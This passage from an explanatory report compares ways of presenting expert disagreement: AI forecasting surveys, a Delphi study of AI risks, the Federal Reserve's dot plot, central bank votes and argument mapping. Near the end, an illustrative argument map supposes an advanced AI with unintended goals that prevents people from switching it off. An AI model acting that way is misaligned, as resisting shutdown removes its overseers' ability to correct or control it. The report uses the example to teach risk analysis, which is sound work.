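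These small rises hide larger individual changes in both directions. Most respondents (74%) stayed within one level of their earlier answer, but 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. If the institute had reported only the averages, the whole panel would have seemed to move up slightly.

The same wave included a question about AGI, defined this time as a commercial system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on nearly all non-physical work at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert's middle estimate for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' middle estimate was 2047.

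Someone who gave exactly these answers would see only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.80 × 50%), so 2050 is not the date by which they would think AGI is as likely as not. Their overall probability would reach 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065. Even this calculation combines medians that may have come from different people, so it may not describe any real expert.

In a shorter-term forecast, the panel estimated the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI system would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median was 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already close to both medians.

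### When an expected share is not a probability

A separate distribution for each expert is useful only if readers know what the numbers are probabilities of. The original version of Murphy and colleagues' paper misstated this for one of LEAP's most quoted results. Respondents in the first wave read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would then choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average answers were 23% for "rapid" and 28% for "slow", which that version reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

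Readers objected in an online forum that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 15% to choose it even if it doesn't, because people will disagree about what they have seen. The share she should predict is

0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 15% = 9% + 13.5% = 22.5%

Her answer nearly matches the panel's average, but she thinks rapid progress is less than half as likely as the paper's wording suggested. A colleague who was certain that progress would be moderate could also answer 23% if he expected 23% of the panelists to judge it differently.

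The researchers asked the question this way because nobody can objectively measure whether progress was "rapid", whereas they can count how panelists vote in 2030 and reward the most accurate predictions. They also argued that a whole panel's judgment is more trustworthy than one member's. After the criticism, they changed the text to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

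The new wording describes the question accurately but doesn't correct the answers already collected. At least one superforecaster said he had misread the question, and others may have done the same, so the average probably mixes predicted shares with ordinary probabilities. One critic suggested asking both how likely each scenario is and how the panel will vote. The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids part of this problem because respondents give the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree. Their answers are real probabilities, but they are still about the panel's future opinion and not directly about AI.

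Readers also complained that even the "slow" scenario assumed considerable progress, including AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an expert eight hours. Respondents who expected less progress had to choose it anyway. The researchers agreed to make clear that a respondent's choice was only the best match among the three scenarios.

### The Delphi study's panel means

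The Delphi study of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, also collected a distribution from each person, but its headline results average across the panel. Its three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each of 24 risks, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming that current practices would continue, and once assuming that governments and organizations would take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. They rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

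The mean estimated probability of catastrophic harm if current practices continue was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for dangerous AI capabilities, at 21.5%, and for weapons and cyberattacks, at 21.0%. With pragmatic measures, both estimates fell to about 12%. Five risks still exceeded 10%, and all 24 exceeded 5%.

An outcome counts as "catastrophic" here if it causes more than a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion, or severe enough damage to democracy or privacy. These estimates are therefore not comparable with the concerned camp's 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study contrasts them with estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030 from forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths.

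The study reports a mean of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval shows how precisely the researchers estimated the panel's mean, not the range of expert opinion. If all 120 participants who claimed expertise in this risk rated it, the interval implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. Since no answers were below zero, some experts must have been far above the mean and many well below it. The study's main chart doesn't show this spread because it averages the experts' distributions for each risk. Participants saw more of the disagreement because the organizers sent them histograms of the panel's answers between rounds.

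The researchers acknowledge that the experts disagreed most about the extremes. Median scores for expected harm clustered around "substantial", the middle level, but experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. The researchers attribute part of this disagreement to the lack of precedents for risks such as misaligned AI, which leaves people with nothing to base their estimates on. Experts estimating the harm from cybercrime can consult the record of past cases.

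Participants also rated how vulnerable different groups are to each risk and how responsible they are for addressing it. The researchers counted a rating as consensus when at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% were exactly on it. When the median was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of the ratings met this standard, compared with 14% when it was "moderately vulnerable". A median near the middle of the scale is therefore weak evidence that experts share a moderate view.

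The study's example of a mostly normative dispute is whether companies that supply computing power and data should answer for harm caused by several AI systems interacting, which depends on how much blame a distant cause deserves. Disputes about vulnerability are mostly empirical, but disputes about responsibility can be partly empirical too, because the researchers defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence and asked for one rating. Two experts could agree about what a cloud provider owes the public and still give different ratings because they disagree about what it can do. Asking about each component separately would show which kind of disagreement it was.

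## The Federal Reserve's dot plot

The Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, has published its policymakers' separate views on interest rates since January 2012. Its Federal Open Market Committee sets a target for the federal funds rate, the rate banks charge one another for overnight loans, which influences the cost of mortgages and business loans. A full committee has 19 participants, 12 of whom vote. Four times a year, each participant submits the rate they consider appropriate for the end of the current year, the end of each of the next two or three years, and "the longer run". The Fed plots each answer as an anonymous dot.

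Unlike the climate scientists and AI experts, the Fed officials who submit dots help set the interest rate they are asked about, so a dot is harder to interpret than an ordinary forecast. The Fed is now reviewing the chart's future.

### What a dot represents

The Federal Reserve (2026) asks participants to assume "appropriate monetary policy", which means the path of rates that each of them thinks most likely to achieve maximum employment and stable prices, as that person interprets those goals. Each dot should therefore show the rate a participant prefers, even if she expects the committee to choose a different one.

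Participants also forecast growth, unemployment and inflation, and each assumes that the committee follows his or her own preferred path for interest rates. The inflation forecasts of 18 participants can therefore rest on 18 different rate paths. The median inflation forecast does not show what would happen if the committee followed the median rate path.

Participants forecast the outcome they think most likely, even if its probability is below 50%. Suppose a participant sees a 40% chance that higher rates will be appropriate by December, a 35% chance that no change will be and a 25% chance that a cut will be. Her dot shows an increase, although she thinks there is a 60% chance that an increase will be wrong. If half of the dots show an increase, the probability of one is not necessarily 50%, and there may be no one on the committee who puts it that high.

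### The June 2026 chart

At its meeting on June 16–17, 2026, the committee kept its target range at 3.50% to 3.75%, which has a midpoint of 3.625%. The dots show midpoints, rounded to the nearest eighth of a point. BasisPoint Insight's *Fed Holds Rates, but Warsh Debut Delivers Hawkish Reset* (2026) lists the 18 dots for the end of the year.

| Appropriate rate at the end of 2026 | Number of dots | Change from June |
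|---|---|---|
| 3.375% | 1 | One quarter-point cut |
| 3.625% | 8 | None |
| 3.875% | 3 | One quarter-point increase |
| 4.125% | 5 | Two increases |
| 4.375% | 1 | Three increases |

The Fed's own table summarizes these answers with a median of 3.8%, a "central tendency" of 3.6% to 4.1% and a range of 3.4% to 4.4%. All three follow from the dots. With an even number of answers, the median is the average of the middle two, here the ninth and tenth:

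(3.625% + 3.875%) / 2 = 3.75%

The Fed's table rounds this 3.75% figure to 3.8%. No participant projected 3.75%, and the committee could not choose it as the midpoint of its target range without abandoning its usual quarter-point steps. The central tendency leaves out the three highest and three lowest projections. In June, this excluded the projections of the only participant who favored a cut and the only one who favored three increases.

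The nineteenth participant, new Fed chair Kevin Warsh, chose not to submit a dot. With 19 dots, the median would have been the tenth. A dot from Warsh at 3.625% or lower would have made the median 3.625%, meaning no change, and a dot at 3.875% or higher would have made it 3.875%, meaning one increase. Continuum Economics, in *Policy may prove less hawkish than the dots, assuming slowing in data*, guessed that he was probably below the median. If so, the headline would have been "no change" had he submitted a dot, instead of one that suggested higher rates.

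The median also doesn't show how few participants took a middle position. Only three favored a single increase, while nine wanted no increase and six wanted at least two. Warsh said his colleagues were evenly split between those who favored the current rate or a lower one and those who favored a higher one. BasisPoint Insight called the committee "divided but hawkishly tilted", meaning it leaned toward higher rates. Both descriptions fit the dots, but a reader could not infer either from the median alone.

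The dots had changed considerably since March, when all 19 participants placed theirs for the end of 2026 within or below the current range, according to Fed Agenda's *Weekly Update*. A war in the Middle East had since pushed up energy prices, and the median forecast for inflation in 2026 had risen from 2.7% to 3.6%.

### What the chart leaves out

Readers cannot tell which dots belong to voting members. In June, the voters unanimously chose to leave rates unchanged, while the dots for December split nine to nine. Continuum Economics suspected that the voters favored lower rates than the group as a whole, but readers cannot check this from the chart.

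The chart also doesn't show participants' reasons or how sure each one is about the rate. Andrew Levin, a former adviser to the Fed's board, complained in BloombergQuint's *How Fed Can Make a Better Dot Plot After December's Misfire* that it gives no information about how likely the path is. Participants do state whether their uncertainty about growth, unemployment and inflation is higher than, lower than or similar to its level over the past 20 years. But the Fed publishes only the number who chose each answer, so readers can't match a participant's uncertainty to a dot.

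The most serious omission is the link between each participant's dot and the same participant's economic forecasts. Suppose two participants expect inflation of 2.2% and 2.8% next year, and they submit rates of 3.6% and 4.1%. The Fed would publish all four numbers without showing which forecast goes with which rate. If the participant who expects 2.8% inflation wants the 4.1% rate, the two may agree about how to respond to inflation and disagree only about how much there will be. New inflation data should then bring them closer together. If that participant wants the 3.6% rate, the two probably disagree about how strongly interest rates affect prices, or about how much unemployment is worth risking to bring inflation down. More inflation data might not do much to resolve either disagreement.

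The Fed releases the linked projections only about five years after the meeting. In *Improving FOMC Communications*, Cecchetti and Schoenholtz (2019) used the September 2012 set to estimate how participants' preferred rates depended on their economic forecasts. Investors can't do the same for June 2026 until the early 2030s.

The Fed could link each participant's projections sooner without publishing names by giving each participant a random number and keeping it the same in every chart, as the climate researchers who studied the Atlantic circulation did with their experts. Money and Banking's *Connect the Dots* called this the simplest and most useful change, and said it would cost nothing. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that Austan Goolsbee, the president of the Chicago Fed, and Loretta Mester, a former president of the Cleveland Fed, have both proposed an anonymous table of this kind. But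 a row with several unusual forecasts would be easier to trace to an official who has described the same outlook in speeches, and participants who worried about this might move their answers closer to everyone else's.

### How investors use the dots

To measure how investors respond to a new dot plot, researchers need to know what investors expected it to show. In a 2026 study, the Chicago Fed took the expected median from two surveys conducted before each release and defined the surprise as the difference between the published median and the expected one. Market expectations at first moved by only part of the surprise. They moved further in later quarters, while the committee's projections moved somewhat toward the market's view. D'Amico, King and Torralba (2026), in *How Do Market Expectations React to the FOMC Dot Plot?*, likewise found that market expectations and the committee's projections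 tend to converge, and concluded that the dots influence expectations but don't fully determine them. Some of this convergence may occur because investors and officials also react to the same economic news.

The June release shows how such a surprise arises. Hilsenrath (2026), in *Fed Survey Report*, had asked former Fed officials and staff for their projections beforehand. They thought the appropriate rate for the end of 2026 was 3.84% but expected the median dot to be 3.60%. The published median was 3.75%, 0.15 points higher than they had expected. Cooper (2026), in *Fed Review-Jun 2026*, reports that investors now expected a quarter-point increase in October 2026 instead of early 2027, and that the peak rate implied by market prices rose by 0.19 points to 4.13%. The committee had also rewritten its policy statement, and Warsh gave his first press conference as chair that afternoon, so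 the dots were not the only cause.

The Chicago Fed's measure depends only on the median. Six officials actually wanted at least two increases, but the measure would record the same surprise if nine officials had chosen 3.625% and nine had chosen 3.875%, so it cannot show whether investors pay attention to the spread.

Investors who do look at the spread could easily mistake it for the range of likely outcomes. In June, the dots for the end of 2028 ran from 2.9% to 3.9%, with a median of 3.4%. The Federal Reserve reports that forecasts of short-term rates that far ahead, made at the same time of year, have typically missed by 2.3 percentage points. This gives a 70% interval from 1.1% to 5.7%, more than four times as wide as the range of dots. The Fed cautions that the interval is only a rough guide, because it is based on ordinary forecasts and the dots are judgments about appropriate policy.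 Even so, the comparison shows that a chart with one number per person can understate uncertainty. Disagreement between AI experts accounted for about half of the total variance in the LEAP survey, but committee members can agree closely about the most likely path and all be wrong by much more than they differ from each other.

*Anchored to the Dot Plot* (Engstrom 2026) tests whether forecasters keep relying on the dots after they have gone out of date. The Fed updates the dots only once a quarter. If forecasters made full use of later news, the gap between their current forecasts and the previous dots would not predict their errors. Engstrom found that this gap does help predict errors in survey forecasts and, more weakly, in market prices, even after he accounted for economic conditions. He concludes that official guidance can make forecasts more accurate on average while slowing the response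 to new information. This finding supports updating the dots more often as much as it supports abolishing them.

### The forecasting record

The dots have sometimes missed by a wide margin as forecasts. In December 2018, the median dot for the end of 2021 was 3.1%. Money and Banking's *Dot-ology* used the Fed's past errors to put a 70% interval around it, from 0.7% to 5.5%. Then the pandemic hit, and the actual target range at the end of 2021 was 0% to 0.25%. In December 2021, the median dot for a year later was 0.9%, but inflation surged, and the committee had raised its target range to 4.25–4.50% by the end of 2022.

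The economy turned out differently than the participants expected, so these misses do not show that they were wrong about the right policy for the economy they expected. But an investor who had used the dots to predict borrowing costs would still have lost money.

Steil and Schuster (2026), in *Why the Fed's Published Inflation Forecasts Are Meaningless*, argue that the inflation forecasts published with the dots are less accurate than private forecasts, and that the medians for two and three years ahead are almost always very close to 2%, the Fed's target. June's projections fit this pattern, with a median of 2.0% for 2028 and a range of 2.0% to 2.3%. The instructions partly explain the pattern, because a participant who assumes that the Fed will follow the right policy will naturally expect it to reach its target within a few years. Such a forecast provides little information about inflation,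 but the interest rate the participant thinks is needed to reach the target can still be informative.

### Information or promise

Critics of the dots worry more about their effect on the people who submit them than about these errors. Steil and Schuster claim that publishing a rate forecast gives officials an incentive to vote for it later, even if newer data have discredited it. Warsh has long made a similar argument about forward guidance, the practice of signaling rate decisions in advance. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference* (2026), he adds that market prices are perhaps the most important information a central bank has. He argues that the Fed can no longer learn from those prices if investors merely repeat what it has told them.

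Jon Hilsenrath, a visiting scholar at Duke University who runs the survey of former officials, has tried to measure how the projections affect policy. *美联储审视点阵图，学者建议改用12个月滚动预测* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, describes his count of 39 major turning points in Fed policy since 2007, when the Fed began publishing quarterly projections. About two-thirds came in the last months of a year, compared with 32% over roughly the previous 20 years. He suggests that year-end projections encourage officials to act before the year ends. He cites September 2025 as an example, when the median projection implied cuts of 0.75 percentage points by December, including that month's cut. The committee cut by exactly that amount, although a government shutdown had since disrupted the economic data.

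The count is suggestive, but it begins more than four years before the first dot plot, so the dots cannot explain all of it. It also depends on which decisions Hilsenrath considered major. In the 2025 example, the officials may simply have forecast correctly. Between March and June 2026, nine participants moved from at or below the current range to above it, which is evidence against the idea that dots bind the people who submit them. Warsh told reporters that his colleagues had submitted their dots in pencil, with big erasers, and did not feel bound by them even six days later.

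According to Marc to Market's *Bernanke Suggests How to Use the Dot Plots* (2016), Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed when it introduced the dots, defended them as a straw poll that gives the chair a sense of the range of opinion before a meeting. He accepted that they show neither the uncertainty of the forecasts nor what officials would do in other scenarios. Another Fed official, quoted by BloombergQuint, called the fact that the dots change with the economy "a design feature, not a flaw". Money and Banking notes that policymakers usually put commitments in the statement they issue after a meeting.

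The chair could conduct this straw poll privately, so the case for publishing the dots has to rest on what the public learns from them. Saphir (2026), in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review*, reports that policymakers credit greater openness, including the dots, with helping investors understand their thinking and making policy more effective. Engstrom's finding of better average accuracy gives this some support. But in June the committee removed forward guidance from its statement and kept the dots, and a reporter told Warsh that the markets had taken the nine dots above the current rate as forward guidance instead.

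### The 2026 review

Warsh announced in June that a task force would review the Fed's communications, including the dots, and said he would not be surprised to see a new framework by the end of the year. He encouraged his colleagues to keep submitting projections in the meantime. He withheld his own again in September, so the September chart also had 18 participants. The task force includes Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England. At the end of November, Hilsenrath expected the task force to send Warsh its recommendations soon.

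The Fed's revised 2027 calendar, published on November 12, no longer has the asterisks that marked the March, June and September meetings as ones with economic projections. This may mean the quarterly projections will end or change, but the Fed has not announced a decision.

Several proposals would replace or supplement the dots with more information about how policymakers would respond to events. In *Warsh's Communications Dilemma*, Cecchetti and Schoenholtz (2026) still want to link each dot to the forecasts behind it. They compare this with Bernanke's plan for a single baseline forecast, owned by the Fed's staff, with alternative scenarios. In *Improving Fed Communications*, Bernanke (2025) pointed out that the Fed explains its decisions less than almost all of its peers do. A third plan, from Bordo, Levin and Levy, would have the committee publish illustrative policy responses to a set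 of scenarios. In November, Anna Paulson, the president of the Philadelphia Fed, expressed a similar preference, saying that a stated path for rates has limited value in normal times and that investors would benefit more from knowing how officials will react to changes in the economy.

These plans differ in how much of the disagreement now visible in the dots they would preserve. A staff baseline would be easier to understand than 19 separate outlooks, but on its own it would not show whether the committee was united or split nine to nine. Scenario responses agreed by the whole committee would not show this either. If each participant answered the same scenarios separately, readers could see whether two officials who want different rates today would also respond differently to the same rise in inflation.

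Hilsenrath would keep the projections but change the date they refer to. The March and September projections are both for the same December, though the September ones are made with six more months of data and only three months to go. He thinks investors are more likely to treat the later ones as promises. He would have every projection refer to a date 12 months ahead, so the March projections would be for the following March. He would also have the Fed discuss scenarios other than its baseline.

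A constant horizon would make it easier to compare the accuracy of different releases, but harder to see when participants had changed their minds. The rise in the median from 3.4% in March 2026 to 3.8% in June was easy to interpret because both figures referred to the end of 2026. With a constant one-year horizon, the medians would have referred to March and June 2027, and part of any difference could have come from the extra three months. The Fed could avoid this problem by asking for projections for both the end of the year and one year ahead, though this would lengthen the questionnaire.

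## Published votes and attributed views at central banks

The Fed publishes its votes by name, although it keeps its dots anonymous. When a member votes against a decision, that afternoon's statement names the dissenter and gives the policy he or she preferred. Some central banks publish more, and others publish no votes at all. Economists have used these records to study whether minority votes help predict later decisions, and whether people speak differently when they know their words will be made public.

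### What five central banks publish

| Central bank | Votes | Members' reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | Every vote, by name | A signed paragraph from each member, released with the decision |
| Riksbank (Sweden) | Objections, called "reservations", by name | Minutes that attribute remarks to each member |
| Federal Reserve | Every vote, by name | Unattributed minutes after three weeks, named transcripts after about five years |
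| Reserve Bank of Australia | Number for and against | Minutes after two weeks, with each side's reasons but no names |
| European Central Bank | None | An unattributed account after four weeks |

The Bank of England added the signed paragraphs in November 2025, as part of what The Irish Times' *Bank of England holds interest rates at 4%* (2025) calls an overhaul of its communications. That month, its nine-member Monetary Policy Committee voted 5–4 to keep its main interest rate at 4%. Central Banking's *Bailey switches sides as BoE holds at 4% in 5–4 decision* lists the governor, Andrew Bailey, among the five. In his paragraph, he wrote that the risk of higher inflation had become less pressing and that he was waiting for more evidence. This showed how close he was to supporting a cut, which a list of votes would not have done. The committee cut the rate at its next meeting, again by 5–4.

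A Riksbank member can enter a reservation against the interest rate, the bank's published forecast of future rates, or both. Two members can therefore agree on today's rate and still record a disagreement about next year's.

The Reserve Bank of Australia's Monetary Policy Board began publishing vote counts without names in July 2025. According to The Adviser, a review of the bank had recommended this partly because other countries' votes had helped investors anticipate policy. Board members from outside the bank may express their own views in public, but the bank's *Monetary Policy Board* (2025) tells them to respect the promise not to attribute votes.

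The Reserve Bank of Australia's first published vote was six in favor and three against, and its *Statement by the Monetary Policy Board* did not mention what the three wanted instead. The board cut the rate unanimously at its next meeting.

The minutes add each side's reasons to the vote count. In November 2026, the board raised its rate from 4.60% to 4.85%, though three of its nine members preferred no change. *RBA board members concerned economy on precipice of 'sharper' downturn* (Tchetchenian, 2026) reports that the majority feared waiting would make inflation harder to bring down, while the other three wanted to see how much four earlier increases had already slowed the economy and worried about housing and unemployment. Readers cannot tell whether the same three people dissented in July 2025, or whether one of them nearly always prefers lower rates.

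The European Central Bank usually decides by consensus. The accounts of its meetings use phrases such as "some members", so readers learn which arguments came up but not how many people accepted them. The case for this secrecy is that it protects the heads of national central banks, who sit on the Governing Council and have to set policy for the whole euro area. If their votes were public, they could face pressure at home to favor their own country.

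### The Bank of England's split in July 2026

At its July 2026 meeting, the Bank of England's committee voted 6–3 to keep Bank Rate at 3.75%. Megan Greene, Catherine Mann and Huw Pill wanted to raise it to 4%. Most economists in a Reuters poll had expected only two votes for a rise, according to Cyprus Mail (2026). Inflation was 2.6%, above the 2% target, and conflict in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices.

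The Bank of England's minutes, *Bank Rate maintained at 3.75%* (2026), show that the two sides agreed on a lot. All nine members thought energy prices were more likely to exceed expectations than to fall short of them. They also agreed that there had been little evidence of "second-round effects", which occur when firms raise other prices and workers seek higher wages in response to expensive energy, so that inflation outlasts the original shock.

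Members disagreed about what this lack of evidence meant. Some took it as a sign that second-round effects would stay small. Others learned little from it, because such effects take time to appear and pay settlements for 2027 had not yet come in. The two invented camps described earlier likewise agreed about a test but disagreed about what its result would mean.

The sides also weighed the possible mistakes differently. The minority cited research finding that it is less harmful to assume strong second-round effects and correct course later than to make the opposite error. The majority thought that borrowing costs, which had risen since the conflict began, already provided enough insurance. One of them, Alan Taylor, warned of a slowdown and lasting damage to the labor market.

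Several members of the majority also indicated what might change their vote.

| Member | What could lead to a different vote |
|---|---|
| Dave Ramsden | A rise if the risks to inflation materialize, or a return to cuts if they subside and underlying inflation keeps falling |
| Clare Lombardelli | Evidence that significant second-round effects are a risk, including from persistently high energy prices |
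| Swati Dhingra | A clearer picture of energy costs and 2027 wages, expected toward the end of the year |
| Alan Taylor | A return to cuts if and when geopolitical uncertainty clears |

In a vote count, these four would be one camp, although Taylor expected the next change to be a cut and Lombardelli described only what might require tighter policy. But none of them named a figure, such as a pay settlement or an oil price, that would be high enough to change their vote, so it is hard for an outsider to check later whether a member's condition has been met.

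In November 2026, the committee voted 8–1 to raise the rate to 4%, its first increase since 2023 (Popowicz, *Bank of England makes first rate hike since 2023*, 2026). The dissenting member, Mann, wanted a larger increase, to 4.25%, according to Xinhua's *Bank of England raises benchmark interest rate to 4 pct* (2026). From the vote count alone, a reader could think Mann opposed raising the rate.

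According to Danske Bank's *Bank of England* (2026), evidence of second-round effects was still limited when the committee raised the rate. The committee acted because the energy shock was large and persistent and the economy had proved more resilient. It also judged that firms were only temporarily shielding consumers by accepting lower profits and using energy they had bought in advance at fixed prices. Members had discussed evidence of second-round effects most in July, but someone who watched only for that evidence would not have expected the rise. The decision was still consistent with the July minutes, in which the committee had warned that it might have to act before the evidence was conclusive, and Lombardelli had mentioned persistent energy prices.

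### Do dissenting votes predict later decisions?

Petra Gerlach-Kristen (2004) tested this in *Is the MPC's Voting Record Informative about Future UK Monetary Policy?* For each meeting, she took the average rate that members had voted for and subtracted the rate the committee set. For July 2026, the result is

(6 × 3.75% + 3 × 4.00%) / 9 − 3.75% ≈ 0.08 percentage points

A positive gap means the dissenters wanted a higher rate. Gerlach-Kristen found that in the committee's early years, this gap helped predict the next change in Bank Rate, even after she accounted for the changes financial markets already expected. The table applies her measure to seven recent meetings.

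| Meeting | Decision | Dissenters | Gap (points) | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Hold at 4% | 4 for a cut | −0.11 | Cut |
| December 2025 | Cut to 3.75% | 4 for no change | +0.11 | Rise |
| February 2026 | Hold at 3.75% | 4 for a cut | −0.11 | Rise |
| April 2026 | Hold at 3.75% | 1 for a rise | +0.03 | Rise |
| June 2026 | Hold at 3.75% | 2 for a rise | +0.06 | Rise |
| July 2026 | Hold at 3.75% | 3 for a rise | +0.08 | Rise |
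| September 2026 | Hold at 3.75% | 3 for a rise | +0.08 | Rise |

The gap pointed in the right direction at six of the seven meetings, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The last four all preceded the same increase, so they count as one success. December's dissenters voted against a cut, which is hardly a forecast of an increase 11 months later.

The February 2026 vote, in which four members favoured a cut, was the one that proved a poor guide to what followed. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary, February 2026* (2026) forecast that inflation would fall to around the target from April, partly because of energy prices, but the conflict in the Middle East then raised those prices. Votes can show which way a committee is leaning given what it knows at the time, but they can't account for a shock its members don't foresee.

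The votes also don't always show a gradual shift in opinion. *Bank Rate held at 3.75% in the UK* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the split in September was 6–3 again, although the committee thought the risks to inflation had moved further upward since July. Gerlach-Kristen's measure was the same at both meetings.

Horváth, Šmídková and Zápal (2012) extended the test to the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland, Sweden and the United Kingdom in *Central Banks' Voting Records and Future Policy*. They simulated committees whose members had imperfect information about the best interest rate. In the simulations, votes helped predict later policy if members voted fairly independently, but not if they deferred too much to the chair. The real votes helped predict later policy in all five countries, and they most closely resembled the votes of the independent committees.

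The voting procedure can also distort the record. In August 2025, four members of the Bank of England's committee wanted no change, four wanted a quarter-point cut and one wanted a half-point cut. In a second vote, the member who wanted the half-point cut supported the quarter-point cut, which produced the 5–4 majority that Central Banking reports. The final vote alone does not show that one member preferred a larger cut.

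None of these studies tests whether dissenters were right about the economy. Dissents could predict later decisions because the dissenters noticed something early, because they persuaded their colleagues, or because everyone eventually responded to the same news. The Swedish economist Lars Svensson repeatedly dissented in favor of lower rates before he left the Riksbank's board in 2013, and the bank cut its rate to zero in 2014. The timing alone can't show that an earlier cut would have been better, although his supporters see it as vindication.

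### Does publication change what members say?

The Fed accidentally gave researchers a way to study how publication affects what policymakers say. Staff recorded the rate-setting committee's meetings to help them write the minutes, and most members believed the tapes were then erased. In 1993, under pressure from Congress, the Fed revealed that it had kept typed transcripts going back many years. It agreed to publish these and future transcripts after about five years. Researchers can therefore compare how members spoke before and after they expected the public to read their words.

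Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used the transcripts to record whether each participant voiced disagreement with the interest rate that the chair, Alan Greenspan, proposed. Formal votes can't show whether publishing the transcripts affected dissent in discussion, because votes were already public before 1993 and a member who objects in discussion may still vote with the chair. Meade and Stasavage found that members became less likely to voice disagreement after the change. This suggests that publicity discourages people from dissenting aloud, although a before-and-after comparison cannot fully separate the effect of publication from other changes in those years.

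In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) looked for both a benefit and a cost of publicity. It might make members prepare more carefully, which they call discipline, but it might also make members avoid opinions that could embarrass them, which they call conformity. They analyzed the transcripts from Greenspan's years as chair, 1987 to 2006, using an algorithm that identifies topics from words that tend to occur together.

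They assumed that newer members had more to gain or lose from their public reputation, so publicity should affect them more. They therefore compared how newer and more experienced members changed after 1993. This comparison removes any influence that affected both groups equally, such as a calmer economy.

Hansen and his colleagues found evidence of both discipline and conformity. When the committee discussed the state of the economy, newer members covered a wider range of topics and used more quantitative evidence, which suggests better preparation. When it discussed what to do about interest rates, they took less part in the back-and-forth, which suggests conformity. To see which effect mattered more, the researchers measured how often other members later talked about the topics a member had raised. Newer members became more influential by this measure, so the researchers conclude that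 the benefit of discipline probably outweighed the harm from conformity.

This conclusion depends on treating influence as a sign of useful contributions, but colleagues might also repeat a topic because it is safe to discuss in public. If newer and experienced members all became equally cautious, the comparison would not show it. The study doesn't conflict with Meade and Stasavage's, because members can arrive better prepared and still be less willing to contradict the chair.

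### What carries over to expert panels

An expert panel could easily copy the Bank of England's practice of publishing signed paragraphs. A few sentences from each respondent can show whether two people with the same forecast have the same reasons, and what might change their minds. A panel on AI could improve on the Bank's practice by asking respondents to name specific conditions, such as a test result by a certain date, and to give their new forecast for each outcome.

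Expert panels may be able to get some of the discipline of publicity without publishing names. The prizes in the LEAP survey give respondents a reason to prepare even though their answers do not affect their reputations. Giving each respondent a fixed random number, as in the Atlantic circulation study, would let readers track individual respondents, which they cannot do with Australia's vote counts. Anonymity matters most for respondents whose employers have a stake in the answers. Someone at an AI company who gives a high probability of catastrophe may have more to lose from being named than a central banker who wants rates a quarter of a point higher.

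The evidence on conformity also supports keeping participants anonymous in Delphi studies. Most expert panels lack a chair as powerful as Greenspan, but a famous researcher could have a similar effect in an open discussion.

Gerlach-Kristen's finding carries over least well. Her dissenters were members of the committee that would make the next decision, so their votes could help bring about the change they predicted. Experts who forecast an AI catastrophe have no such vote on the outcome. A rise between surveys in the share of a panel that considers a catastrophe likely may help predict the panel's next median, but it isn't comparable evidence about whether the catastrophe will happen. The Bank of England's committee also meets eight times a year and soon learns what happened to inflation, which gives researchers a long record to test. A panel that forecasts outcomes for 2100 can build a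 similar record only from questions that resolve much sooner.

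## Mapping the arguments behind the forecasts

The Bank of England's signed paragraphs give each member's reasons, but a reader has to compare nine of them to find where the members disagree. An argument map makes this comparison easier, because each person can point to the step they reject. Some maps also include a probability for each step, which shows how much each disagreement adds to the gap between two forecasts.

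### Building an argument map

Suppose a panel disagrees about whether people will lose control of an advanced AI system by 2050. The mapmaker writes that conclusion at the top and splits the case for it into premises:

- A: Some advanced system will have goals its developers did not intend.
- B: The system will be better able to reach those goals if nobody can switch it off.
- C: Criminals will steal a system, remove its safeguards and lose control of it.

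Neither A nor B supports the conclusion without the other, so they share one arrow on the map. C gets its own arrow because it would support the conclusion even if A and B were false.

The mapmaker then adds objections. The objection that developers will notice bad goals during testing goes next to A. Another objection is that a system might benefit from staying on and still be unable to stop anyone from switching it off. This is compatible with both A and B, so the argument needs another premise, D, that the system will be capable enough to prevent a shutdown. Much of mapping consists of finding unstated premises like this one.

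Finally, panelists mark the premises they reject, or give each premise a probability. Someone who rejects premise A needs evidence about the goals AI systems acquire, while someone who rejects premise D needs evidence about the systems' capabilities.

The difference between joint premises and separate reasons matters most when the map has numbers. Suppose a panelist gives A 50%, B 80% if A is true, and D 50% if both are true. The chance that all three hold is 20%. If she gives C 10% and considers it independent of the others, the chance that at least one of the two routes leads to a loss of control is

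1 − (0.80 × 0.90) = 28%

A mapmaker who wrongly treated C as a fourth joint premise would get 2%.

Safety engineers use the same logic in fault trees, which show how component failures, human errors and outside events could combine to damage a reactor core. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that people dispute the structure of catastrophic AI scenarios as well as their probabilities. Engineers can check how a reactor's parts connect, but choosing the premises for an argument about AI already means taking a position on part of the debate.

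### Carlsmith's six premises

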